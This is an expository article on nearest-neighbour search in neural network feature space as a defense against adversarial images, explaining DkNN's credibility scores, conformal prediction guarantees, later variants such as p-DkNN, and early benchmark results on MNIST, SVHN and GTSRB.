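# Nearest-neighbour search in deep feature space as a defense against adversarial images

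## What are adversarial examples, feature spaces and nearest neighbours?

Nearest-neighbour search in deep feature space is a family of defenses for image classifiers, the programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. An attacker can fool a classifier by deliberately making a small change to a picture, so that a person still sees a panda but the classifier outputs some other label. These defenses find the stored pictures closest to the new one, measuring closeness with the numbers that a neural network computes internally, and use those neighbours to check or replace the network's answer. Early versions appeared in 2018 and 2019. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) still describe classifiers' vulnerability to such changes as a well-known challenge that deserves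 more research. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) examines it in convolutional networks, the kind that the early defenses protect.

### From pixels to a confident answer

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values at each pixel, comes to 3,072 of them. A deep neural network passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output, combines the numbers using weights that the network learned in training, applies a simple non-linear function, and hands on a new list. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, write the whole network as nested functions:

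$$f(x) = f_{l-1}(\dots f_1(f_0(x)) \dots)$$

The list of numbers that a layer outputs is that layer's *representation* of the image, and the space of all such lists is the layer's feature space. A representation of 256 numbers is a point in 256 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers is a point on a map. Early layers typically respond to shapes and colours, and later ones to parts of objects. By the last layers, the classes are far enough apart that a simple linear rule can separate them.

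That linear rule gives each class $j$ a score $z_j$, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into positive values that add up to 1:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_p e^{z_p}}$$

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax values are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rises to 6, its softmax value becomes 0.99. These values depend only on the gaps between the scores, so they don't measure whether the image resembles anything in the training data. A strange input that happens to push one score far above the others therefore gets a value close to 1, which people tend to read as the network's confidence.

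In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested an attack on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The attack could shift each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. This is a large change, but they note that people still read such digits without difficulty. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a smaller shift produced 87.15% errors, and the network gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Papernot and McDaniel also write that networks are often more confident when an adversarial example has misled them than when they label an ordinary image correctly.

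### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They looked for the smallest overall change $r$ that would make a classifier give an image $x$ a chosen wrong label. In one figure, the network labelled a set of images "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see, though it had recognised all the originals correctly. Their comparison with random noise on handwritten digits shows that the direction of a change matters far more to an attacker than its size. The network was still right 51% of the time when the noise was so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, while deliberate changes roughly a sixteenth as strong brought its accuracy to zero.

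Later work mostly turns the problem round. Instead of looking for the smallest change that works, the attacker fixes how much change is allowable and does as much damage as possible within it:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x' :\, D(x, x') \le \epsilon} L(x', y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $L$ is the loss, which training minimizes and which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. $D$ measures the distance between the original and the altered image, and $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*, the largest distance allowed. The classifier may still label the solution $x'$ correctly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines $x'$ as an adversarial example only if it stays within the budget and the classifier gets it wrong. Many papers also require that the classifier got the original right.

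Most papers measure the budget with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets the attacker change every value by up to 0.01. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 0.01 gives an L2 size of about 0.55, and so does changing only one value by 0.55. An L2 budget of 0.6 allows both changes, but an L-infinity budget of 0.01 allows only the first. In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) divide the L2 size of the change by the L2 size of the image, so their budget of 0.06 means a change 6% as large as the image. Comparing budgets from different papers therefore requires knowing the norm and the scale each one uses.

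Either norm is a rough stand-in for whether a person would see the same thing. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of limit highly restrictive as a model of real attackers, but they defend it because it is exact enough to test against and because a system that fails under it will almost certainly also fail under more realistic conditions.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that such small changes can have a large effect because they add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit in the network multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if the shift per input stays the same. With 3,072 inputs, $m = 0.1$ and a shift of 0.01, the sum grows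 by about 3. If that sum were a class score, the odds of the class against any rival whose score stayed the same would rise about twentyfold.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack for finding a damaging change. For an L-infinity budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
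2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which tells the attacker for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it increases the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Project back: pull any value that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original to the edge of the budget, and keep all values within the valid range for pixels.
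5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then perhaps start again from another random point and keep the best result.

One round of PGD is $x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)\right)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss climbs fairly steadily and levels off after a few rounds. When they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks whose loss has a usable gradient. A count of neighbours has no usable gradient because it stays flat and then jumps, so an attacker has to adapt PGD before using it against a neighbour vote.

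### The nearest-neighbour rule

A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier needs almost no training. It stores labelled examples, finds the $k$ closest to a new input, and outputs the most common label among them. Suppose that a layer of a network represents each image with two numbers, that the classifier has stored five labelled images, and that a new image is represented by (2, 2).

| Stored image | Label | Representation | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity |
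|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | (2.5, 2) | 0.50 | 0.994 |
| B | cat | (2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.949 |
| C | cat | (1, 1.5) | 1.12 | 0.981 |
| D | dog | (4, 4) | 2.83 | 1.000 |
| E | dog | (5, 3) | 3.16 | 0.970 |

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. With this measure, the answer is "dog" for $k = 1$, "cat" for $k = 3$, because B and C outvote A, and "dog" again for $k = 5$. University of Illinois lecture notes explain that a larger $k$ smooths the boundaries between classes and makes the result depend less on any one stored example. However, it also counts votes from more distant examples.

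Cosine similarity, the measure that Papernot and McDaniel use, compares directions and ignores lengths. It is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths, and a value of 1 means that they point the same way. The three closest images by this measure are D, A and C, so the vote for $k = 3$ changes to "dog". Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours identically once every representation is rescaled to length 1, because the squared distance then equals 2 minus twice the similarity. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) rely on this equivalence when they attack the method in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*.

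The rule can run on raw pixels, but it does poorly on anything more complicated than digits. On CIFAR-10 it reaches about 40% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%, according to *Cs231n Intro To Image Classification*, a reposted set of university course notes. The notes attribute this to the distance measure, which depends more on background and colour than on content. Compared pixel by pixel, a photograph of a dog can be closer to one of a deer on the same lawn than to one of the same dog from another angle.

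Distance between representations captures similarity better than pixel distance does, probably because of training. A network can label images correctly only if its later layers bring together pictures that share a label and play down differences that don't affect it. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, tested a related claim against 484,000 human judgments. In the main test, people saw a small image patch and two distorted copies and chose the copy closer to the original. Distances between network representations agreed with those choices far better than pixel distance or the usual image-quality formulas did. Blurring, for example, changes a picture a great deal to the eye but little in pixel distance. Networks with random weights did much worse than trained ones, so the advantage comes largely from learning.

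The patches were only 64 pixels square, so the study concerns fine visual likeness and doesn't show whether two different dogs end up close together in feature space. Classification accuracy is a more direct test of that. On MNIST, Sitawarin and Wagner got 95.74% accuracy from a neighbour vote on the images themselves and 98.83% from Papernot and McDaniel's method, which finds neighbours in a network's layers. The network alone scored 99.24%.

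All of these results come from images that nobody had altered to mislead a network. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already raised the concern that if two images look identical to a person but fall into different classes in a network's representation, distance in that representation is a flawed measure of similarity. An adversarial example and its original are such a pair, so a defense that searches for neighbours in feature space has the same problem.

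### What the attacker knows

A claim that a defense works means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, can change and knows. The attacker's knowledge is usually described as white-box (the attacker knows everything), black-box (the attacker knows neither the model nor the defense) or gray-box (anything in between). For a neighbour-based defense, white-box knowledge includes the stored examples, because predictions depend on them as a network's predictions depend on its weights. Sitawarin and Wagner give their white-box attacker the training set, the value of $k$ and the distance measure along with the network.

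The meaning of "gray-box" varies, so a reader comparing results has to check what the attacker lacked. Dubey and colleagues define it as having no direct access to the model but some knowledge of what went into it, such as the training data. In their experiments, however, the gray-box attacker computes the attack on the same network that does the classifying and lacks only the defense. Zhao and Cho (2018), in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, likewise treat the store of examples as hidden and the rest of the system as known.

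*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive* attack as one built after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model. Running ordinary PGD against a network is not an adaptive attack if a neighbour vote makes the actual decision, even if the attacker knows every parameter. Attackers also don't have to use gradients. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that anyone who can compute a gradient can ignore it and use only the loss, so a white-box claim must also hold against gradient-free attacks.

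In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defenses published at leading machine-learning conferences, even though the developers of each had tried to test it against adaptive attacks. No single attack strategy would have broken all thirteen. Vassilev and colleagues still call for strong adaptive testing of any new defense, and they include adaptive attacks in their definition of white-box attacks.

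### Support among stored examples

Neighbour-based defenses share the idea that a wrong answer should have weak support among stored examples. Papernot and McDaniel argue that if an adversarial panda starts out as a panda in pixel space and the network ends by calling it a school bus, some layer must have moved its representation away from the pandas and towards the buses. Its neighbours at the early layers should therefore still be pandas, and the mismatch with the final label reveals the attack. This fails if the attacker can also bring the image close to stored buses at the earlier layers, which the idea does not rule out.

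Defenses use neighbours in three ways. One is to replace the classifier. The network still computes representations, but the labels of the nearest stored examples determine the prediction. Papernot and McDaniel's method does this with neighbours pooled from all layers. An attacker has to change which stored examples are closest, because changing the network's own output does not by itself change the prediction.

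Another defense is to have the network classify an image using its neighbours in place of the image itself. Dubey and colleagues find the stored images nearest to the suspect one, run the classifier on those, and take a weighted average of its softmax outputs. They reason that a tampered picture has left the image manifold, the thin region of pixel space that natural images are supposed to occupy, but that its neighbours are still on it. Zhao and Cho do something similar inside the network. They blend the neighbours' representations, weighted by how well each matches the input, and pass the blend to the final classifier. The blend always lies between the representations of real examples, whatever the attacker did to the original image.

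The remaining use of neighbours is to flag suspicious inputs, which the system does when the neighbours disagree too much with the prediction. Papernot and McDaniel's method uses neighbours for both voting and flagging. It gives each answer a credibility score, which is low when the input's neighbours disagree more than those of ordinary held-out images do. Flagging an image does not recover the right label, so someone has to decide what happens to it, and a threshold strict enough to catch attacks will also flag some clean images. The attacker now has to produce both a wrong label and neighbours that look normal for that label.

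## How does a deep nearest-neighbour classifier reach a prediction and a credibility score?

Papernot and McDaniel's deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN) method uses a network trained in the usual way and changes only how it makes predictions. Each prediction comes from a vote of neighbours at all layers. DkNN also outputs confidence and credibility scores, both based on conformal prediction, a statistical method from the late 1990s.

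### The algorithm

Before classifying new images, the defender runs the whole training set through the network and stores each layer's output for each image, along with the image's label. The defender also needs a calibration set of labelled images that the network never trained on. A network tends to group its training images more neatly than new ones, so calibrating on training images would make almost every new image look unusual. Papernot and McDaniel took their calibration images from the test data and excluded them from evaluation. They used 750 images for MNIST, 750 for SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street) and 850 for GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes).

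When a new image $x$ arrives, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run $x$ through the network and keep the output of each of its $l$ layers.
2. At each layer $\lambda$, find the $k$ stored training images whose representations have the highest cosine similarity to that of $x$. A hashing scheme speeds up this search.
3. Collect the labels of those $k$ images in a list $\Omega_\lambda$, keeping repeats.
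4. For every possible label $j$, count the neighbours, over all layers, that carry a different label. This count is the nonconformity of $x$ with label $j$:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left|\{ i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \}\right|$$

5. Find the fraction of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least as large. With $A$ as the list of calibration scores, each computed with the image's true label, this fraction is the empirical p-value of label $j$:

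$$p_j(x) = \frac{\left|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \ge \alpha(x, j)\}\right|}{|A|}$$

6. Output the label with the largest p-value as the prediction. Its p-value is the credibility, and the confidence is 1 minus the second-largest p-value:

$$\text{credibility} = \max_j p_j(x), \qquad \text{confidence} = 1 - \max_{j \neq \text{prediction}} p_j(x)$$

Every layer supplies exactly $k$ neighbours, so $\alpha(x, j)$ equals $lk$ minus the number of votes for $j$. The label with the most votes therefore has the smallest nonconformity, and no other label can have a larger p-value. Calibration shows whether that label's vote count is normal for this network and this kind of image, which the raw count alone cannot show.

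### Why the two scores differ

Suppose a network has four layers, $k$ is 75, and the calibration set holds 750 images. A handwritten digit arrives, and its 300 neighbours vote like this:

| Label | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Nonconformity | Calibration scores at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 75 | 60 | 90 of 750 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 250 | 0 of 750 | 0 |

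The remaining ten votes go to other digits, each with a nonconformity of at least 290, so their p-values are also 0. DkNN predicts 5 with a credibility of 0.12 and a confidence of 1.

Confidence depends on how much support the rival labels have, and it is 1 here because no calibration image had as little support for its true label as this image has for 6 or any other rival. Credibility depends on the support for the winning label, 5. It is low here, even though 5 easily beats the alternatives, because 88% of the calibration images had fewer dissenting neighbours. The digit may be a badly written 5, something that isn't a digit, or a tampered image, and the credibility score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

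Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999), in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, defined the confidence and credibility scores for another kind of classifier, the support vector machine, and recommended rejecting predictions with low credibility when mistakes are serious. In one test, they trained it on 500 postal digits to tell 8s from all other digits. It misclassified three of 100 new digits, with confidence of 95%, 96% and 99% and credibility of 4.6%, 4.5% and 0.8%. They don't report how many of the 97 correct predictions had equally low credibility, so the test doesn't show how many correct predictions a credibility threshold would reject.

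### Why every layer votes

Papernot and McDaniel use every layer partly because a tampered image's neighbours in the early layers should contradict its final label. They also expect the early layers to make attacks harder. A small change to an image grows as it passes through successive non-linear layers, so it is still small at the first layer. To place an image of a panda among stored images of buses there, the attacker may have to draw something that looks like a bus, which a person would notice.

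DkNN's weakness is that it only adds up the dissenting neighbours across layers, without requiring each layer to agree with the prediction. Suppose an attacker alters another image of a 5 so that all its neighbours at layers 2, 3 and 4 are 6s, but only 15 of its 75 neighbours at layer 1 are. Label 6 then has 240 votes and a nonconformity of 60, so the image gets the same credibility, 0.12, as the unattacked 5 in the table. The neighbours at layer 1 mostly have a different label from those at the later layers. That mismatch should reveal the attack, but the total doesn't show which layers the dissenting neighbours came from.

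For clean images also, most of the neighbours whose labels differ from the prediction come from the early layers, where classes are still mixed together. In the worked example, 35 of these 60 neighbours come from layer 1. The security argument therefore depends most on the layers that carry the least information about the class.

### Neighbours as explanations

A person can inspect the training images behind a nearest-neighbour prediction. Papernot and McDaniel demonstrated this on a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which Stock and Cissé had used in a study of bias. ResNet, a widely used image network, labelled the photograph "basketball". Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten training images of that class closest to the photograph at the last hidden layer. These showed seven black and three white basketball players, often with a ball in the air similar in colour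 to the football.

They then cropped the football out of the photograph. The label changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players. Many had a green background, white clothes and a raised hand, like the photograph. Papernot and McDaniel concluded that the ball had probably contributed to the first label, perhaps alongside skin colour.

The crop is better evidence for that than the neighbours are, because cropping the photograph changed the label. The neighbours helped in choosing what to crop. They came only from the class ResNet had already chosen, so they show what the photograph shares with that class but not whether another class was closer. ResNet also computes its label from weights, without looking up neighbours, so its nearest images are only a clue to how it chose the label. DkNN bases its own predictions on the neighbours, so an attacker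 who changes them also changes the explanation.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns p-values into a set of labels. Choose an error rate $\delta$ and keep every label whose p-value exceeds it:

$$\Gamma_\delta(x) = \{\, j : p_j(x) > \delta \,\}$$

This set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) shows that the guarantee holds for any data distribution that meets it and for any nonconformity measure.

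Suppose the new image's score, computed with its true label, is added to the list of 750 calibration scores. If all 751 images came from the same source, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank, so the chance that it is among the 75 largest is 75 in 751, just under 10%. A rule that drops a label only when its score ranks that high therefore drops the true label less than 10% of the time. The resulting set of labels is valid whatever the score measures, even if it is a crude count of neighbours. However, a poor score tends to leave many labels in the set, which makes it less useful.

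Conformal prediction originally retrained the classifier for every new input. Saunders and colleagues solved a new optimisation problem for each label the input might have, which would be impractical for a deep network. DkNN uses *inductive* conformal prediction, which trains the network once and compares new images with the calibration set. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) formally states this variant's guarantee, which requires only that the scores be exchangeable.

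In DkNN, Papernot and McDaniel depart slightly from the theory by leaving the new example out of the p-value, so their confidence can reach exactly 1. Saunders and colleagues include it, which here would mean adding 1 to both the count and the total. The worked example would then have a credibility of 91/751, or 0.121, and a confidence of 0.9987. Without this correction, a true label can get a p-value of 0 about once in 751 images, but the difference hardly matters with a calibration set this size.

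Credibility is never smaller than the true label's p-value, so the guarantee means that a system that flags every image with a credibility of 0.05 or less will flag at most about 5% of ordinary images. The defender can therefore choose the false-alarm rate in advance. The theory does not give the share of attacks that the same threshold will catch.

Neither credibility nor confidence is the probability that a label is correct. In the worked example, the p-values of all ten digits add up to 0.12, whereas probabilities would add up to 1. Conformal prediction doesn't support Papernot and McDaniel's description of confidence as a probability about which label is true. Shafer and Vovk stress that the 95% attached to a prediction set describes the procedure before anyone sees the data. It doesn't apply to each particular set, since an empty one is certain to be wrong.

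Their example with iris flowers also shows how much credibility depends on the chosen measure. They had the sepal lengths of 24 plants from two species, and a new plant with a longer sepal than any of them. Using the distance to the nearest plant of each species, they predicted the right species with 92% confidence and 32% credibility. With the distance to each species' average length, confidence was 96% and credibility 8%. With a third measure, based on the boundary between the species, the figures were 92% and 100%. The guarantee holds for all three measures, even though the new plant looks very unusual under the second and entirely typical under the third.

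The guarantee is also an average over all inputs. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that Barber and colleagues proved no method can give an exact guarantee for each kind of input without assumptions about the data. Papernot and McDaniel calibrated on 850 images of traffic signs, about 20 per class, and used one scale for all classes. Results for a sign that the network often confuses with others could fall far short of the target while common signs keep the average up.

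### From counting neighbours to measuring distance

A count of labels leaves out how far away the neighbours are. An image unlike anything in the training set still has 75 nearest neighbours at each layer, and if they all share a label, its nonconformity is 0 and its credibility is 1.

Dziedzic, Rabanser, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed this with a toy problem in *p-DkNN*. They trained a small network on three clusters of points in a plane and set each method's threshold so that it accepted 96.5% of ordinary points. Then they tested points ten standard deviations beyond the centre of one cluster, and points in the gap between the clusters. DkNN accepted all of the first group and 99.9% of the second. Their method, p-DkNN, accepted none of either group.

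p-DkNN works with distances. At each layer it finds the $k$ nearest images in a held-out validation set and groups their distances by class. A standard test (analysis of variance) checks whether the average distances of the classes differ at all. If they do, a t-test for each pair of classes checks which one is closer. p-DkNN corrects the results for the number of tests and averages them across layers, doubling the average because the layers depend on one another. It then predicts the class that is closest by the widest margin, but only if the smallest of the combined p-values falls below a chosen threshold. Otherwise it gives no answer. It also rejects an image that lies too far from the region occupied by stored examples of the predicted class.

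A large p-value supports a label in DkNN because the null hypothesis is that the label is correct. In p-DkNN, the null hypothesis is instead that no class is closer than the others, so a small p-value supports a prediction and the classifier abstains by default.

Dziedzic and colleagues say DkNN's uncertainty estimate is not statistically well-founded, which seems too harsh for ordinary images, since the conformal guarantee applies to a neighbour count as much as to any other score. The t-tests in p-DkNN also rest on assumptions that are hard to meet. They treat the distances within a class as independent samples, but p-DkNN selects the smallest distances, all measured from one point. p-DkNN does clearly add the use of distance.

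Its advantage under attack is smaller than it first appears. Dziedzic and colleagues tested both methods with a feature-space attack, which pushes an image's representation towards that of an image from another class. They set the thresholds so that both methods accepted nearly the same share of clean images, between 89% and 96% depending on the dataset. The table gives their acceptance rates and accuracies on attacked images. Multiplying the acceptance rate by the error rate gives the share of attacked images that a method accepted and labelled wrongly.

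| Dataset | DkNN accepted | Correct among those | Accepted and wrong | p-DkNN accepted | Correct among those | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 44.2% | 73.2% | 11.8% | 16.1% | 13.3% | 14.0% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 71.6% | 52.3% | 34.2% | 38.9% | 14.6% | 33.2% |
| SVHN | 68.6% | 37.3% | 43.0% | 57.1% | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| GTSRB | 51.6% | 10.2% | 46.3% | 45.2% | 14.2% | 38.8% |

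On MNIST, p-DkNN accepted far fewer attacked images than DkNN, but most of the extra images it rejected were ones DkNN had labelled correctly, and it accepted slightly more wrong answers. It did better on the other three datasets, but the improvement was clear only on traffic signs. Both methods did worse against ordinary PGD on SVHN with an L-infinity budget of 0.03. p-DkNN accepted 92.9% of those images and labelled 3.1% of them correctly, compared with 94.6% and 3.0% for DkNN.

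Dziedzic and colleagues argue that images which fool p-DkNN tend to carry visible traces of the wrong class, and illustrate this with a handwritten digit that has a faint second digit in the background. They report that a strict version of their method rejected 10% of clean MNIST images, on a task where networks are about 99% accurate. They then loosened the tests and gave the deeper layers more weight. This rejects fewer clean images but gives less weight to the early layers, which were supposed to constrain the attacker.

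Newer scores also use distance or rank, though the idea is older than DkNN. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) traces nearest-neighbour scores to Shafer and Vovk and notes that they work in any space, including feature space. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) describes CONFINE, a 2025 method by Huang and colleagues that uses one layer, chosen in advance. Its score is a ratio of average cosine distances:

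$$\frac{\text{average distance to the } k \text{ nearest examples with label } y}{\text{average distance to the } k \text{ nearest examples with any other label}}$$

An ordinary image might have averages of 0.1 and 0.5, a ratio of 0.2, while a strange image, far from everything, might have 0.8 and 0.9, a ratio of 0.89. Both could get a unanimous vote under DkNN, but CONFINE separates them. CONFINE can also compute p-values for each class separately, which helps when some classes are rare. Because it uses a single layer, it cannot check whether layers agree.

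*DANCE* (2026) uses the rank of the neighbours. It collects their labels from the nearest outwards, and uses calibration data to decide how far to go so that the true label is among them often enough. *Conformal Robust Set Estimation* (2026) uses the distance to the $k$-th neighbour, with $k$ just over half the sample, because a few outliers barely change that distance. This protects against contaminated data, which is a different problem from an attacker changing the test image.

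### When the input comes from an attacker

All of these scores rely on the new image being drawn in the same way as the calibration images, because otherwise the 751 ranks in the argument above are not equally likely. An attacker breaks this condition by altering an ordinary image according to how the network and its stored examples respond. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the altered image is no longer exchangeable with clean calibration data, so the standard guarantee does not apply.

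For DkNN, this means that the true label's p-value can fall to almost zero while a wrong label's p-value rises. The method detects an attack when the true label has lost support and no other label has gained enough to replace it. Conformal prediction gives no reason to expect this, so only experiments can show how often it happens. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* cites a later result by Barber and colleagues that bounds the loss of coverage by a measure of how far the data are from exchangeable. An attacker who chooses the worst available input can make that distance large, which weakens the bound.

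Since 2022, a line of work called robust conformal prediction has tried to restore the guarantee. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues with starting it and sets out the shared idea, a *conservative score*. This is a provable lower bound on the nonconformity that the image could have had before the attack:

$$\underline{\alpha}(x', y) \le \alpha(x, y) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ within the budget of } x'$$

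If the true label was in the prediction set for the clean image $x$, it must also be in the set that the defender builds from $\underline{\alpha}$ for the altered image $x'$. The guarantee for clean images therefore also holds for altered images, but the sets are larger.

Researchers obtain the bound in several ways. Gendler and colleagues used randomized smoothing, which averages the score over many noisy copies of the image so that it changes only slowly as the image changes. The 2025 paper uses networks whose output provably changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) also describes a version that uses neural network verification software. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs only one noisy copy for smoothing. Its guarantee holds on average over the noise, and an attacker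 who knew the noise beforehand could break it.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) observes that these methods all take the representation as given and limit how far an attacker can shift the score. This is awkward for a neighbour count, which can in principle jump from 300 to 0 when 300 neighbours are used. To bound the count, a defender would have to limit how far the representation can move at every layer, then assume that every stored image that could enter the list of neighbours does. If those limits were loose, the lowest possible nonconformity would be 0 for every label, so the prediction set would contain every label.

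Even a tight bound would make it harder for DkNN to flag strange inputs, because lower scores raise the p-value of every label, including the wrong ones. A robust prediction set keeps the true label by tolerating strange inputs, whereas DkNN relies on strange inputs having low credibility.

The same conflict arises if the defender attacks the calibration images. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, studied this for a softmax-based score. Stronger attacks on the calibration set raise coverage at test time. If the defender doesn't know how strong the real attack will be, coverage can't be held at an exact target, but it can stay within a band, such as 87% to 93% for a 90% target, over a range of attack strengths. A stronger calibration attack shifts that range towards stronger attacks without widening it.

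Qian and Xing used the same single-step attack for calibration and testing in their experiments. They argue that the guarantee doesn't depend on the particular attack, but exchangeability requires calibration and test images to come from the same process, and equal attack strength alone doesn't ensure that. Someone attacking a neighbour vote would use a method built for it. If a defender filled DkNN's calibration set with attacked images, having many dissenting neighbours would count as normal, and attacked inputs would get ordinary credibility scores.

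## What did the first tests of deep nearest neighbours show?

In 2018, Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the house numbers of SVHN and the traffic signs of GTSRB. Their networks were small, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, or two fully connected layers for the traffic signs. They chose 75 neighbours per layer by grid search, and used MNIST mainly to check that their code worked.

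On ordinary images, the neighbour vote was about as accurate as the network it replaced. DkNN scored 99.1% on MNIST (against 99.2% for the network), 90.9% on SVHN (against 90.6%) and 93.6% on GTSRB (against 93.4%).

### Credibility on ordinary and unfamiliar images

Papernot and McDaniel wanted credibility to match accuracy, so that DkNN would be right about 30% of the time on images with a credibility of 0.3. The plain network's softmax confidence matched accuracy more closely. They still preferred credibility, because softmax confidence was above 0.8 for almost every test image, while credibility scores covered the whole range on a hard dataset such as SVHN.

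Credibility is a p-value, though, so some ordinary images get low credibility however accurate the method is. When Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN in 2019, rejecting every image with credibility below 0.1 cut accuracy on clean MNIST images from 98.83% to 91.15%. Without rejection, DkNN mislabelled 1.17% of the images, so it had labelled at least 86% of the rejected images correctly.

Papernot and McDaniel also used high credibility to find questionable labels, though they hadn't designed it for that. They searched the test sets for images where DkNN confidently disagreed with the official label. The examples they show are mislabelled or ambiguous, including an MNIST 4 labelled as a 9. They found no such errors among the traffic signs.

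They then gave the networks images unlike their training data. The MNIST network received the letters A to J in computer fonts, from the NotMNIST dataset, and the SVHN network received images of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. Each network also received its own test images rotated by 45 degrees.

| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Mean softmax confidence | Mean DkNN credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
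| MNIST | NotMNIST letters | 33% | 6% |
| MNIST | Rotated digits | 31% | 9% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 52% | 15% |
| SVHN | Rotated house numbers | 33% | 18% |

The columns are not directly comparable because, with ten classes, the largest softmax value cannot be below 10%, whereas credibility can fall to 0. For a filter, the gap in scores between unfamiliar and ordinary images matters more. That gap is wide on MNIST, since clean digits had a mean credibility of 66% in Sitawarin and Wagner's version. Papernot and McDaniel write in their introduction that credibility on unfamiliar images was below 10%, which is true for MNIST but not for SVHN. They give only averages, which don't show how many unfamiliar images would pass a threshold.

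### Attacks that ignore the defense

Next, Papernot and McDaniel attacked the plain network with three standard methods and ran DkNN on the resulting images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, changes every pixel value by the full budget in a single step. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps within the budget, like PGD without the random start. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for the smallest L2 change that makes the network choose another label. None of these attacks accounts for the neighbour vote.

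| Dataset | Attack | L-infinity budget | Network accuracy | DkNN accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.25 | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | CW | none | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 0.05 | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 0.05 | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | CW | none | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 0.1 | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 0.1 | 6.5% | 13.6% |
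| GTSRB | CW | none | 3.0% | 74.5% |

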